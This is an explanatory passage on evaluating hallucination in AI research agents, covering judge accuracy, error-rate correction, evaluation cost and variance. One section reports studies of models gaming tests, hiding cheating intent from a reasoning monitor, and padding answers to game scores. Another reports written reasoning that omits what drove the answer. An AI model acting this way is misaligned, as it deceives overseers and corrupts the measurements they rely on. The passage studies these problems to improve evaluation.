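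Evaluators can report how often each combination of process and outcome occurs. Suppose two agents each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. The first leaves an unsupported claim uncorrected in 10 of those 70 trajectories, and the second does so in 40. A reviewer who has to trust the supporting evidence as well as the answer would have good reason to prefer the first agent.

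## How far can the judge and the recorded process be trusted?

Every process measure depends on a judge's labels. Marking a supported claim as unsupported raises the hallucination rate and can also distort any persistence or propagation score that uses that label. The record may also be incomplete, because a provider may show only part of an agent's work, and the reasoning a model writes down may not be what led it to its answer.

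### How accurate the judges are

HalluHard's judge checks claims against the full text of sources, while SAFE uses only search snippets. For each atomic claim, HalluHard's judge runs up to five rounds of searches, opens the most promising web pages and PDFs, and selects about 1,500 words of relevant passages. It then judges whether the cited work exists and matches the citation (reference grounding) and whether the work supports what the target model says about it (content grounding). A claim that fails either test counts as a hallucination.

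To check the judge, Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students label more than 120 claims from ten responses to research questions. The researchers also tested SAFE and an OpenAI model with web search on the same material.

| Comparison | Agreement on reference | Agreement on content |
|---|---|---|
| One human with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's judge with the humans | 97.0% | 87.9% |
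| OpenAI model with web search, with the humans | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE with the humans | 94.0% | 81.8% |

Reading full documents seems to help the judge. In about half the cases where HalluHard's judge was right about content and SAFE was wrong, SAFE had too little text to decide. For example, SAFE rejected a claim about rare particle decays because the snippets described only a general review of the subject. HalluHard's judge opened the review and found the passage supporting the claim.

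But the advantage rests on very few claims. The percentages for content are consistent with a comparison on 99 claims, where HalluHard's judge matched the humans on 87 and SAFE matched them on 81. The sample seems to be smaller than 120 because it includes only claims on which the two humans agreed. If so, it leaves out the hardest cases, and the judge falls further short of human reliability than the gap between 87.9% and 92.5% suggests.

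In a second check, one person reviewed 100 of the judge's verdicts on legal claims and agreed with 94% on reference and 86% on content. Seeing the judge's verdicts may have made the reviewer more likely to agree. Neither check covers medical guidelines or code. For code, the benchmark uses a different judge that reads the whole response at once.

Many of the disagreements were about strictness. The judge rejected one reference because the citation gave the article's last page as 644 instead of 645. The two students also differed over whether a source's content must use the claim's own terms or only express the same idea. The designers have to decide what counts as support before a better judge can resolve such a disagreement.

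Zhan and colleagues instruct DeepHalluBench's judge to accept a claim when the evidence is ambiguous, while HalluHard's judge must reject a claim that its source supports only in part. The same report could therefore have a lower hallucination rate on DeepHalluBench than on HalluHard, so the two benchmarks' rates aren't comparable.

Zhan and colleagues tested their claim checker on two existing datasets. It reached 95.2% accuracy on FEVER, a large set of claims to check against Wikipedia, and 87.3% on SciFact-Open, which uses scientific claims and abstracts. The SciFact-Open result is probably the better guide to the checker's accuracy, because they chose its similarity threshold by comparing five values on FEVER, and 95.2% is the best of the five results. FEVER also appears in the name of the small model that settles the clear cases, which suggests that its developers trained it on that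 dataset. Neither test covers the judge's other work, such as deciding whether an action departs from the user's request.

For those decisions, two annotators with experience in fact-checking reviewed 20 trajectories, which contained about 8,800 claims, actions and other units. Their agreement was κ = 0.83. Cohen's κ corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

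If two annotators each mark 90% of units as correct, they will agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% by chance. Agreement on 97% would then give a κ of 0.15/0.18, or 0.83. This is high, but it measures only the agreement between the two humans, not the judge's agreement with them.

The evidence about the judge comes from three rounds of review, in which annotators found discrepancies in 71%, 46% and then 4% of units. Zhan and colleagues revised the judge's prompts after each round but appear to have used the same 20 trajectories throughout, so the 4% may partly reflect prompts fitted to those examples. The annotators also worked quickly, at 10 to 20 seconds per unit, whereas Fan and colleagues' students needed about five minutes per claim (about ten hours for some 120 claims) because they had to read the papers first.

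Even a 4% error rate is a problem when measuring rare events such as propagation, because a few wrong labels could account for most of a system's score.

### Where judges go wrong

A single verdict doesn't show why a judge made a mistake. Zhang, Belcak and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, divide hallucination detection into four steps and test each one separately, using 12,000 cases from summarisation, question answering and style transfer (rewriting a text in another style). Suppose a source says that a bridge opened in 1932 after eight years of work, and a summary says that it opened in 1932 after six years. The judge has to:

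1. split the summary into a claim about the opening year and a claim about the length of the work;
2. find the sentence in the source that bears on each claim;
3. decide that the sentence supports the first claim and contradicts the second;
4. locate the error in the summary, at the words "six years".

An early mistake can cause errors in later steps. If the judge gets each of the four steps right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all four right only 81% of the time.

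Zhang and colleagues found that models struggle mainly with the second step, finding the evidence. Training on examples of this step substantially improved their performance on it. All the models also did considerably better when they worked through several steps than when they gave a verdict immediately. This supports the design of HalluHard's and DeepHalluBench's judges, which retrieve evidence before they decide. *RLSeek* (2026) trains a model to quote the relevant part of the source at each step of its checking. This consistently improved detection on two datasets.

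*Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2026) identifies two other causes of error. Judges tend to flag a text for leaving out a detail, even when instructed to check only what the text states. They also have difficulty with true claims that are absent from the source, because these match what the judge learned in training. The first error makes the measured hallucination rate too high, and the second makes it too low.

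More elaborate detectors don't necessarily solve these problems. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), a basic language-model judge was competitive with leading specialised detectors on tasks with retrieved documents, though all had ample room to improve. Errors in the reference labels also made detection worse, so a benchmark for judges, like any other, needs carefully checked human labels.

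### Correcting a measured rate

A judge's errors bias the hallucination rate in a predictable way if their frequency is known. Sensitivity is the share of hallucinated claims that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of supported claims that it passes. The observed rate combines correct flags with false alarms:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

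Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that grade other models.

Suppose a judge flags 30% of claims as hallucinated, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.88. The corrected hallucination rate is (0.30 + 0.88 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.88 − 1) = 0.18/0.78, or about 23%. Out of 1,000 claims, about 231 are hallucinated, and the judge flags 208 of them. It also flags 92 of the 769 supported claims, so almost a third of its 300 flags are wrong.

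The same judge would understate a high hallucination rate. If 80% of claims were hallucinated, it would flag only 74% of all claims. It would also shrink every difference in that rate between models to 78% of its true size, because sensitivity + specificity − 1 is 0.78.

An agreement rate can't replace sensitivity and specificity because it doesn't separate false alarms from missed hallucinations. HalluHard's best system had a measured hallucination rate of about 30%. If the judge is wrong about 12% of that system's claims, in line with its 87.9% agreement on content, the true rate could be anywhere from 18%, if every error is a false alarm, to 42%, if every error is a missed hallucination. Fan and colleagues publish only agreement rates, which aren't enough to show where in this range the true rate lies.

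Researchers therefore need a calibration set, a sample of claims labelled by both the judge and people. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) estimates sensitivity from the claims in this set that people marked positive and specificity from the rest. In the example above, suppose the judge labels 1,500 claims and people label a separate random sample of 100. The estimate of sensitivity would be rough because it would rest on only about 23 hallucinated claims. With all sampling errors included, the 95% confidence interval for the corrected rate would be 23% plus or minus about nine percentage points. If people labelled 400 claims instead, the margin would fall to about five points. Both margins assume that claims are independent, and they would be wider if many claims came from the same conversation.

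*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against applying the correction in every case. The variance of the corrected rate grows with 1/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)², so a poor judge makes the result very uncertain. If both values are 0.7, their sum minus 1 is 0.4, and the correction makes sampling error in the observed rate 2.5 times as large. The corrected rate can also be negative. If the judge in the example flagged only 10% of a model's claims, the formula would give −2.6%, which could be due to chance or to a specificity that doesn't hold for that model.

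### When judge errors change a ranking

If the judge had the same sensitivity and specificity for every model, its errors would change the models' scores but not their ranking, apart from chance. But its error rates may depend on how a model writes and what it cites. Fan and colleagues found that Claude cites significantly more encyclopedic sources than GPT, and that GPT more often retrieves research papers. A judge that reads only snippets would probably reject more of GPT's supported claims, because the evidence is more likely to be deep inside a PDF.

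The figures in this example are invented. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 for both models.

| | True rate | Specificity | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, which cites encyclopedias | 25% | 0.95 | 26.3% |
| Model B, which cites research papers | 22% | 0.85 | 31.5% |

Model B hallucinates less but appears to hallucinate more. Correcting both models' rates with the same average sensitivity and specificity would not change their order, so the evaluator needs human labels for a sample of each model's claims.

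Sources that the judge can't open cause a similar problem. Under HalluHard's instructions for legal claims, the judge must answer "No" when asked whether a claim is hallucinated if a technical fault prevents it from checking the source. If such claims stay in the total, a model that cites many inaccessible pages will look more reliable than it is. Fan and colleagues avoided the most serious case by leaving out Gemini with web search, because their judge could not open the links it returned.

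A judge may also make different errors on models from its own family. HalluHard uses GPT-5-mini to judge claims by GPT-5 and related models, among others. If the judge and the target model learned the same falsehood from similar training data, the judge may accept it more readily. Having the judge read the cited source reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because judges have trouble ignoring what they learned in training. Relabelling a sample with another developer's judge would show whether the ranking depends on the choice of judge.

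### What the record leaves out

Process measures cover only the steps that an evaluator can see. Zhan and colleagues had no structured logs for the commercial research agents, so they reconstructed the trajectories from the agents' web pages. They treat these reconstructions as a proxy for the process that each provider chooses to show. The process shown for Grok left out the planning.

Hiding steps can make an agent look more factual than it is. Suppose an agent makes 100 claims while it works, 20 of them unsupported, but its website displays only 60 claims, including 6 of the unsupported ones. The measured rate of unsupported claims is then 10% instead of 20%. A benchmark that averaged whatever scores were available would also favour a provider that hid the steps on which its agent did worst. Evaluators should therefore report missing measures as missing and compare systems only on steps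 that all of them show.

Even a complete transcript would not show whether the written reasoning led to the answer, because a model can compute an answer in its internal layers and then write a plausible argument for it. Researchers call reasoning faithful if it reflects what determined the answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Averaged over the types of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time, so anyone relying on the reasoning would usually have missed why the answer changed.

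Following a hint takes little work, though, so a model can do it without writing anything down. Von Arx, Deng and colleagues (2025), at the evaluation organisation METR, repeated the experiment with hints that required complex reasoning. When models needed written reasoning to use a hint, the reasoning almost always showed that they had used it. They conclude that reasoning can be highly informative even when it is not a complete account. Together, the two results suggest that a transcript is more reliable as a record of a long calculation than of a small influence, such as a user's stated opinion. Both studies used models from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

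Two papers look more directly at when a model settles on its answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) tries to decode and alter answers that a model has already committed to, and *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) examines reasoning that may have no effect on the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines the gap between the reasoning that open-weight models write before answering and the answers they then give. A judge that reads only the reply would miss information that appears in the reasoning.

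Faithfulness scores also depend on a judge, usually a program or model that decides whether the reasoning acknowledges a hint. The judge's errors bias these scores as they would bias a hallucination rate. If 25% of responses truly acknowledge the hint, a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.88 will give a measured rate of 31.5%.

Doubts about faithfulness matter less for measuring how often an agent makes unsupported claims than for determining whether those claims caused a wrong answer. If an agent writes that a patient takes aspirin and no document supports it, the claim is unsupported whether or not it influenced the diagnosis. It also stays in the context, where later steps can reuse it. A hallucination rate for intermediate claims is therefore still meaningful. But a transcript alone can't establish that the aspirin claim caused a wrong diagnosis, because that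 depends on what would have happened without the claim.

An evaluator can test whether a claim in the recorded trajectory affected the final diagnosis by removing or correcting the claim, rerunning the rest of the trajectory several times, and comparing the diagnoses with those from unedited reruns. A similar test can check whether an agent relied on the evidence it cites. If an agent cites a treaty's text for the year 1994, the evaluator can change the year on that page to 1996 and run the agent again. If it still answers 1994 and cites the page, the page probably wasn't the source of its answer. These tests are possible only when the evaluator controls the agent's context and search results, which rules out most commercial research agents.

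### Learning to look careful

Once developers train a model to improve a process score, the score may become less informative, because the model can learn what makes research look good to the judge instead of how to do better research. The clearest evidence comes from programming rather than factuality. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga et al., 2025) studied an OpenAI reasoning model that learned to cheat on coding tasks, for example by making the tests pass without solving the problem. The model often stated its plan openly in its written reasoning, so a second model could detect the cheating by reading that reasoning.

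They then penalised the model during training whenever the monitor found signs of cheating in its reasoning. With strong optimisation, the model continued to cheat, but its reasoning no longer revealed the intention to cheat. A factuality score that rewards phrases such as "let me verify this" could similarly produce more statements about checking without more checking.

Agents can use simpler tricks to game scores based on ratios. An agent with 6 unsupported claims out of 40 has a grounding score of 0.15 on DeepHalluBench. Adding 20 obvious, well-cited claims lowers the score to 0.10, although all 6 unsupported claims remain. HalluHard samples up to five claims from each response, which Fan and colleagues say makes scores more comparable between long and short answers. But padding an answer this way also lowers the average share of errors in a random sample. An agent could also lower its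 neglected-evidence score on DeepHalluBench by taking just one claim from each group of relevant passages.

A common reply is that evaluators should score steps they can check from outside, such as searches and citations, instead of relying on stated reasoning. This makes some forms of pretence much harder. A model can easily write that it consulted a court ruling, but if the test software records every page request, evaluators can check the log. A judge can also compare a quotation word for word with the cited page.

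An agent can open ten pages and ignore them, or cite a real source for a claim that the source doesn't support. When GPT-5.2-thinking had web search, only 6.4% of its claims on HalluHard's research questions failed the check on whether the cited source exists, but 51.6% failed the check on whether the source supports the claim. A score that only counted valid citations would have missed most of these failures.

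Stated reasoning can also reveal things that actions don't. In Baker and colleagues' experiments, before any training against the monitor, a monitor that read the reasoning caught 95% of the cheating, while one that saw only the actions caught 60%. Discarding the reasoning would lose this evidence, so a safer approach is to record it but keep it out of the training reward, and to base the score on checks that the source itself supports the answer. CiteVQA, the document benchmark on which models often cited the wrong evidence, includes such a check. According to The Decoder's *AI models often give the right answers*, a model gets credit only if its answer is correct and its citation points to the right place in the document. To decide which documents are essential, the benchmark's software removes them one at a time and tests whether a model can still answer the question.

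## What does an interactive evaluation cost, and what do cheaper designs give up?

Building an interactive test is a one-time cost, mostly for people's time, and each model tested adds a further cost, mostly for model calls. Many ways of saving money also remove evidence about how one step of an interaction affects the next, and collecting that evidence is usually the reason for making a test interactive.

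### Building the test

Someone has to write the scenarios, have experts review them, compare the user simulator with real people, and keep the test working as models and websites change. HalluHard has 950 opening questions on law, research, medicine and programming. Fan and colleagues saved effort on these by reusing published legal questions and having GPT-5-mini write others from paper abstracts and medical guidelines, but experts still reviewed the questions. Validating a simulator takes further work, for which Zhou and colleagues used 451 participants.

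Zhan and colleagues reconstructed DeepHalluBench's trajectories from web pages, partly because direct programmatic access to the agents was too expensive, and they had to check the extracted steps against the pages. They also ran two open-source agents on every candidate question to find the 75 that caused the most hallucinations. They checked the 25 unanswerable questions manually.

The audit of 20 trajectories covered about 8,800 units. At 10 to 20 seconds per unit, one pass would take an annotator between 24 and 49 hours. If other trajectories are about as long, auditing six agents on all 100 questions would take one person roughly 730 to 1,470 hours.

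A finished test also needs upkeep. Software that reads a provider's web page may stop working when the page changes, and questions about obscure facts become easier as newer models train on more recent data. Xuan and colleagues recommend keeping tasks private or refreshing them regularly so that developers can't tune their systems to the test. Each refresh repeats part of the cost of building the test.

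### Where the running cost comes from

Suppose an evaluator tests *M* systems on *S* opening questions and repeats each conversation *R* times. Each conversation has *T* turns, and the judge checks *k* claims per response. The running cost is then

cost = *M* × *R* × *S* × (*C*_conversation + *T* × *k* × *C*_check),

where *C*_conversation pays for the target model and the user simulator, and *C*_check is the price of checking one claim. Repeating the conversations multiplies the whole bill, while checking more claims raises only the judge's part.

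Providers charge for tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, calculates the cost of a task as *p*_in × *x* + *p*_out × *y*, where *x* and *y* are the numbers of input and output tokens, and *p*_in and *p*_out are the prices per token. Fees for searches and other tools are extra.

Long conversations are expensive because a model usually receives the whole history again at every turn. If each user message has *u* tokens and each reply has *a*, the input at turn *t* is *u* + (*t* − 1)(*u* + *a*). Adding up all *T* turns gives

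total input = *Tu* + (*u* + *a*) × *T*(*T* − 1)/2,

which grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. With 100-token questions and 900-token replies, a conversation of 3 turns uses 3,300 input tokens and one of 30 turns uses 438,000. The output grows only tenfold, from 2,700 to 27,000. The user simulator reads the same history, so its input grows in the same way.

Many providers reduce this cost by caching the work already done on repeated text and charging less for that text. If repeated input costs a tenth of the normal price, the 30-turn conversation costs as much as 46,500 ordinary input tokens. Even with this discount, the repeated input grows with the square of the number of turns. The problem is worse for research agents, which may add a long web page at each step. An agent that adds 5,000 tokens at each of 40 steps and keeps everything would read 3.9 million tokens of accumulated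 history for a single question.

### HalluHard's bill

To control costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 of the 250 opening questions in each of the law, research and medicine domains. With three turns and up to five claims per response, each model configuration produces at most 100 × 3 × 5 = 1,500 claims per domain, or 76,500 across the three domains and 17 configurations. The actual number is lower because some responses contain fewer than five claims. For example, GPT-5.2 without extended reasoning produced 1,267 claims in the legal domain. The programming questions add another 10,200 responses to check.

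Checking all 76,500 claims by hand would be impractical. The two students who labelled about 120 claims took "around 10 hours for both annotators", which could mean ten hours each or ten hours between them. If each spent ten hours, they worked at 12 claims an hour, and one person would need 6,375 hours, or more than three years of full-time work, to check every claim once. If they spent ten hours between them, a single check would take about 3,200 hours, and 6,375 hours would cover two independent checks.

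The automatic judge costs about a third as much as an OpenAI model with web search and takes roughly as long. Searches for ten responses cost about $0.11, so the search fees for 76,500 claims would be about $70. The rest of the judge's cost comes from running GPT-5-mini.

Even when software does almost all the judging, people still have to label a sample to correct for the judge's errors. At 12 claims an hour, 400 labels take about 33 hours. The judge may make different errors on different models, so each of the 17 configurations may need its own 400 labels, which would take about 570 hours in total.

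### Why more claims per conversation add little precision

If HalluHard's 1,500 claims were independent, a measured hallucination rate of 30% would have a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 2.3 percentage points. But claims from one conversation share a topic, sources and sometimes an earlier mistake, so a second claim from the same conversation adds less information than a claim from a new one.

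With *m* claims per conversation and a correlation of ρ between them, *N* claims carry as much information as

*N*/(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent claims. HalluHard has up to 15 claims per conversation. If ρ is 0.2, the divisor is 1 + 14 × 0.2 = 3.8, so 1,500 claims are worth about 395, and the margin is 4.5 points instead of 2.3. The value of 0.2 is only an assumption, but researchers can estimate the correlation from the judge's labels.

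The table shows other ways to divide the work, with the same correlation and a 30% hallucination rate.

| Conversations | Claims checked in each | Total claims | Equivalent independent claims | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 300 | 214 | ±6.1 |
| 100 | 15 | 1,500 | 395 | ±4.5 |
| 100 | 30 | 3,000 | 441 | ±4.3 |
| 250 | 3 | 750 | 536 | ±3.9 |
| 200 | 15 | 3,000 | 789 | ±3.2 |

Doubling the claims checked per conversation from 15 to 30 reduces the margin of error by only 0.2 points. Checking one claim per turn in all 250 conversations would give a more precise estimate than HalluHard's design and take half as many checks, but it would require 150 more conversations.

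The best number of claims to check per conversation depends on the price of a conversation relative to a check. If a conversation costs as much as *r* checks, checking √(*r*(1 − ρ)/ρ) claims per conversation gives the most precise result for a fixed budget. With ρ at 0.2, this is 4 or 5 claims when a conversation costs as much as 5 checks. Checking 15 claims would be best if a conversation cost as much as 56 checks, which is plausible for an expensive model with web search but less so for a small one.

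### What agent benchmarks cost in practice

Published prices for hallucination tests are rare, but the prices of agent tests give an idea of the scale. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) collected the fees for running agents on benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs many agents under the same conditions. The last column gives the number of medium-difficulty tasks, which Ndzomga proposes as a cheaper substitute for the full set.

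| Benchmark | Tasks | Median cost of one run | Highest cost | Medium-difficulty tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online Mind2Web (websites) | 300 | $276 | $1,610 | 95 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 50 | $163 | $1,600 | 21 |
| GAIA (general assistance) | 165 | $140 | $2,829 | 82 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 65 | $67 | $625 | 4 |
| CoreBench Hard (reproducing research) | 45 | $66 | $510 | 15 |
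| USACO (programming contests) | 307 | $56 | $276 | 93 |
| τ-bench Airline (customer service) | 50 | $22 | $180 | 28 |

A full set of runs with a typical agent costs about $800. The cost depends much more on the model and its surrounding software than on the benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, the cost per task ranged from $0.08 to $32. Conversations with a simulated airline customer were comparatively cheap, at a median of $0.44 each. These benchmarks mostly measure whether a task succeeded, so a test that also checks every claim would add the cost of the judge. Newer models also have different prices.

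The leaderboard's original evaluation cost roughly $40,000 for nine benchmarks, with one run per configuration. Running each configuration eight times would cost about $320,000, which a large developer can afford but most university groups and independent evaluators can't. Smaller groups can still run a conversation test on a few models, but they may have to choose between testing more systems, asking more questions and repeating the runs.

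### How much scores change between runs

A single run can be misleading because a model's output is partly random and tools don't always respond the same way. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran most models 64 times on each question in GAIA and on each of 50 questions picked at random from the 824 in FRAMES, which tests whether a system can find and combine facts from several documents.

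They separate two sources of variation. The between-question variance, σ_b², reflects differences in difficulty. The within-question variance, σ_w², reflects different results on the same question. With *n* questions and *T* runs of each, the variance of the average score is

σ_b²/*n* + σ_w²/(*nT*).

More runs per question reduce only the second term, while more questions reduce both. For GPT-5 with web search on FRAMES, the two variances were almost equal, at about 0.09 each. Its accuracy was 77.3%, with a margin of about 8.5 points after 3,200 runs on 50 questions. By the same formula, running those 50 questions once each would have given a margin of 11.7 points. Running all 824 questions once each would have given a margin of about 2.9 points with about a quarter as many runs, assuming the other questions vary similarly.

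Treating repeated runs as independent makes the result look too precise, just as it does with claims from one conversation. Mustahsan and colleagues also give a simpler formula that assumes independence, which would produce a margin of only 1.5 points for the same 3,200 runs.

Their main measure of consistency is the intraclass correlation coefficient,

ICC = σ_b²/(σ_b² + σ_w²).

A low coefficient means that much of the variation comes from rerunning the same questions. On GAIA's hardest questions, it was 0.30 for GPT-4o with search and 0.63 for GPT-5 with search. These figures imply a within-question variance of about 0.04 for GPT-4o and 0.09 for GPT-5, which doesn't support Mustahsan and colleagues' conclusion that GPT-5 is much more consistent. GPT-4o's results varied less because it failed nearly every time (its accuracy was 6.6%). GPT-5 still has the higher coefficient because some questions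 were much easier for it than others, which raised its between-question variance by more than its within-question variance. Evaluators should therefore report the within-question variance itself, as Mustahsan and colleagues recommend.

HalluHard gives a rough idea of how much hallucination rates vary. Fan and colleagues tested GLM-4.7 at three temperatures, which control how randomly a model chooses its words. The average rate across all four domains stayed between 77.1% and 77.5%, but the rate in the legal domain went from 67.7% to 64.6% to 69.4% as the temperature rose. Temperature therefore probably matters little, but a difference of up to five points between two models in one domain could be due to chance.

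Some variation also comes from runs where the agent never really attempts the task. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) counts a run as a genuine attempt only if it beats a trivial score by a set margin, and analyses the variation among genuine attempts separately. In a factuality test, an agent that returns an empty report because its search tool failed has made no false claims, but counting it as accurate would be misleading. Excluding runs by their outcome can bias the results, so the paper reports the variance with and without the excluded runs.

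Using every available question before repeating any gives a more precise average. Repeats are still necessary to find out whether the same user would get different answers on different days. Mustahsan and colleagues found that their consistency estimates stabilized after 8 to 16 runs per question on easier tasks and about 32 on the hardest.

### Checking fewer claims and running fewer tasks

**Sampling claims** is the simplest way to reduce the judge's work. The judge found 128 claims in the ten responses used to test it, or about 13 per response, so checking only five per response cuts the work by about 60%. A random sample is enough to estimate the overall hallucination rate, but it works poorly for studying propagation. To see that a model reused a false claim from the first turn in the third, the judge must check both claims. If it randomly samples five claims from each response, it will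 select both only about 15% of the time ((5/12.8)²). A test of propagation should therefore check every claim in fewer conversations, or sample claims from the first turn and search later turns for each one.

**Using a small verifier first**, as DeepHalluBench does, reduces the average cost of a check. If a small check costs 1 unit, a large one costs 50, and 30% of claims need both, the average cost is 1 + 0.3 × 50 = 16 units. But the larger model never reviews claims on which the small model is confidently wrong. Sending the larger model a random sample of the claims the small one settled would help estimate how often this happens.

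A judge can also stop as soon as it finds an error. HalluHard's programming judge looks for invented installation instructions, packages and functions, and moves to the next category after finding one example. This shows which types of error a response contains, but not how many of each, so it can't distinguish a program with one invented function from one with ten.

**Choosing informative tasks** reduces the number of runs. Ndzomga keeps only tasks that 30–70% of earlier agents solved. If agents solve a task with probability *p*, its value for telling them apart is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at 50% and zero when every agent solves the task or every agent fails it.

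This rule removed 44–70% of tasks on the seven benchmarks with enough medium-difficulty tasks. Agent rankings on the remaining tasks had an average rank correlation of about 0.93 to 0.95 with rankings on the full benchmark. Random subsets of the same size sometimes did much worse, with correlations as low as 0.54. But evaluators first need results from at least five to ten agents on the full benchmark, and a large jump in ability can make the selection obsolete.

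The reduced set is much less reliable for estimating agents' scores than for ranking them. Ndzomga replies that full benchmark scores are also poor estimates of ability, because their tasks aren't a representative sample. That is a good defence for a leaderboard, but users of a medical assistant need to know how often it invents facts, not only that it does so less than its competitors. The rule would also remove questions on which almost every model repeats the same falsehood, and those may be the most important to test.

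*Beyond Outcomes* (2026) describes several other methods, which adapt the test to each model by learning which tasks to give it. These methods are easier to apply to fixed questions than to conversations, because two models may face different follow-up questions after the same opening. *EarlyEval* (2026) studies stopping a run early and predicting its outcome from information such as the reference answer and records of other agents' runs. A stopped run can't show whether the agent would have corrected an unsupported claim or repeated it.

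**Sharing environments and records** saves work because other researchers can reuse a simulated website or a set of logged conversations instead of making their own. Ndzomga's analysis was possible only because two leaderboards publish every agent's result on every task, which costs them almost nothing extra. Xuan and colleagues support sharing but warn that the field could settle on a few environments too early. Developers might then learn the peculiarities of a shared simulator, and every test that uses it would miss the same problems.

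### Snapshots of risky decisions

A more drastic way to cut costs is to skip most of the interaction. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) freezes an agent's history just before a decision that often leads to hallucination, and asks each model only for the next action. An action counts as hallucinated if it is unfaithful to the task instructions, the earlier steps or what the agent can currently observe.

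In one case, an agent has to send two colleagues separate messages about their passwords. After writing to Mike Chen, it tries to open a conversation with Mark Johnson, but the click fails and Mike's conversation stays on the screen. The snapshot contains the instructions, the earlier actions and this screen. A faithful model tries again to open Mark's conversation, while a hallucinating one assumes the click worked and sends Mark's password information to Mike.

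To collect such cases, Zhang and colleagues ran agents in six environments, including simulated offices, websites and a desktop computer. They read the records, discarded failures with other causes, and kept only decisions where the history contained enough evidence to act correctly. Because this was slow, they had OpenAI's o4-mini write variations of these snapshots. For example, it replaced a colleague's unanswerable question with other plausible questions and left the rest unchanged. Variations of one snapshot share almost all of their context, so, like claims from one conversation, they probably add less precision than the same number of independent cases would.

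Once the snapshots exist, testing a model takes only one reply and one judgment per case, with no working website or virtual computer. In the earlier example, the last turn of a 30-turn conversation uses 29,100 input tokens, compared with 438,000 for the whole conversation. Every model also receives the same input. The score can still vary because o4-mini, which also serves as the judge, can label the same case differently. Two repeat runs with more random settings matched its original labels in only 85% and 82% of cases.

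Among models with complete results, all of them older, the share of hallucinated actions ranged from 29.0% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 44.2% for Llama 3.1 70B. The type of situation mattered more than the model. When the user's goal was impossible, these models hallucinated in 41–65% of cases, but pop-up advertisements and notices misled them in at most 15%.

These rates describe behaviour at points that the researchers selected for risk, but they don't measure how often a model would reach such points. Suppose model A reaches such a point in 10% of its runs and hallucinates in 60% of those, while model B reaches one in 40% of its runs and hallucinates in 30% of those. Model B looks better on snapshots, but it hallucinates in this way in 12% of all runs, compared with 6% for model A.

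A snapshot also removes the effect of the model's own earlier actions. The history comes from another agent, so the tested model may have to deal with a mistake it would never have made or would have described differently. The test also stops after one action, so it can't show whether the model later notices the error or builds on it. In Xuan and colleagues' terms, this is a static test that uses material from interactions. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and call for tests that let the interaction continue.

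Evaluators can recover some of this evidence by running a smaller number of full conversations with each model. They can measure how often the model reaches the risky situations and save snapshots that contain its own earlier claims. They can then let the model continue for a few turns from each snapshot to see whether it repeats or corrects an error. Continuing a text conversation takes only a user simulator and a few more model calls, but an agent that changes files or websites needs a working copy of the environment, restored to its state at the snapshot.

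## Do findings from a specialised benchmark hold elsewhere?

A test confined to one profession is easier to grade well than a broad one. In law or medicine, experts can review the questions and settle most disputes by consulting an authoritative text, and the designers know who would ask each question and what harm a wrong answer could do. Fan and colleagues, for example, could draw on verified legal questions and published clinical guidelines for HalluHard. Ding and colleagues could remove key evidence from a case in MedBench v5 only because doctors agree on which evidence a diagnosis needs. A broad test covers more of what people ask, but its designers can rarely give each subject this much care.

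Whether a finding from a specialised benchmark holds elsewhere depends on the kind of finding. A rate, such as "30% of claims lack support", is the least likely to hold because it depends on the questions, the users and the grading rules. A ranking of models holds if the new setting affects all the models about equally. An explanation of why errors occur can hold even where the rates and rankings differ, but researchers have to test it again in the new setting.

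### Rates and rankings across HalluHard's domains

The table shows hallucination rates for two leading models from late 2025, with and without web search.

| Domain | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
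| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

With search, Claude has the lower average by 8 points but the higher rate in programming by 13. Which model is better therefore depends on the user. If programming makes up a share *w* of someone's use and the other three domains split the rest equally, the expected rates are

Claude: 30.6(1 − *w*) + 29.0*w*

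GPT: 45.7(1 − *w*) + 15.8*w*.

GPT has the lower rate for anyone who spends more than about 53% of their use on programming (*w* > 0.53). For a firm that uses the models only for law and programming, the threshold is about 16%. Four domains are also too few to settle which model hallucinates less in general. If they were a random sample of all uses, the 95% confidence interval for Claude's 8-point lead would extend about 27 points either side.

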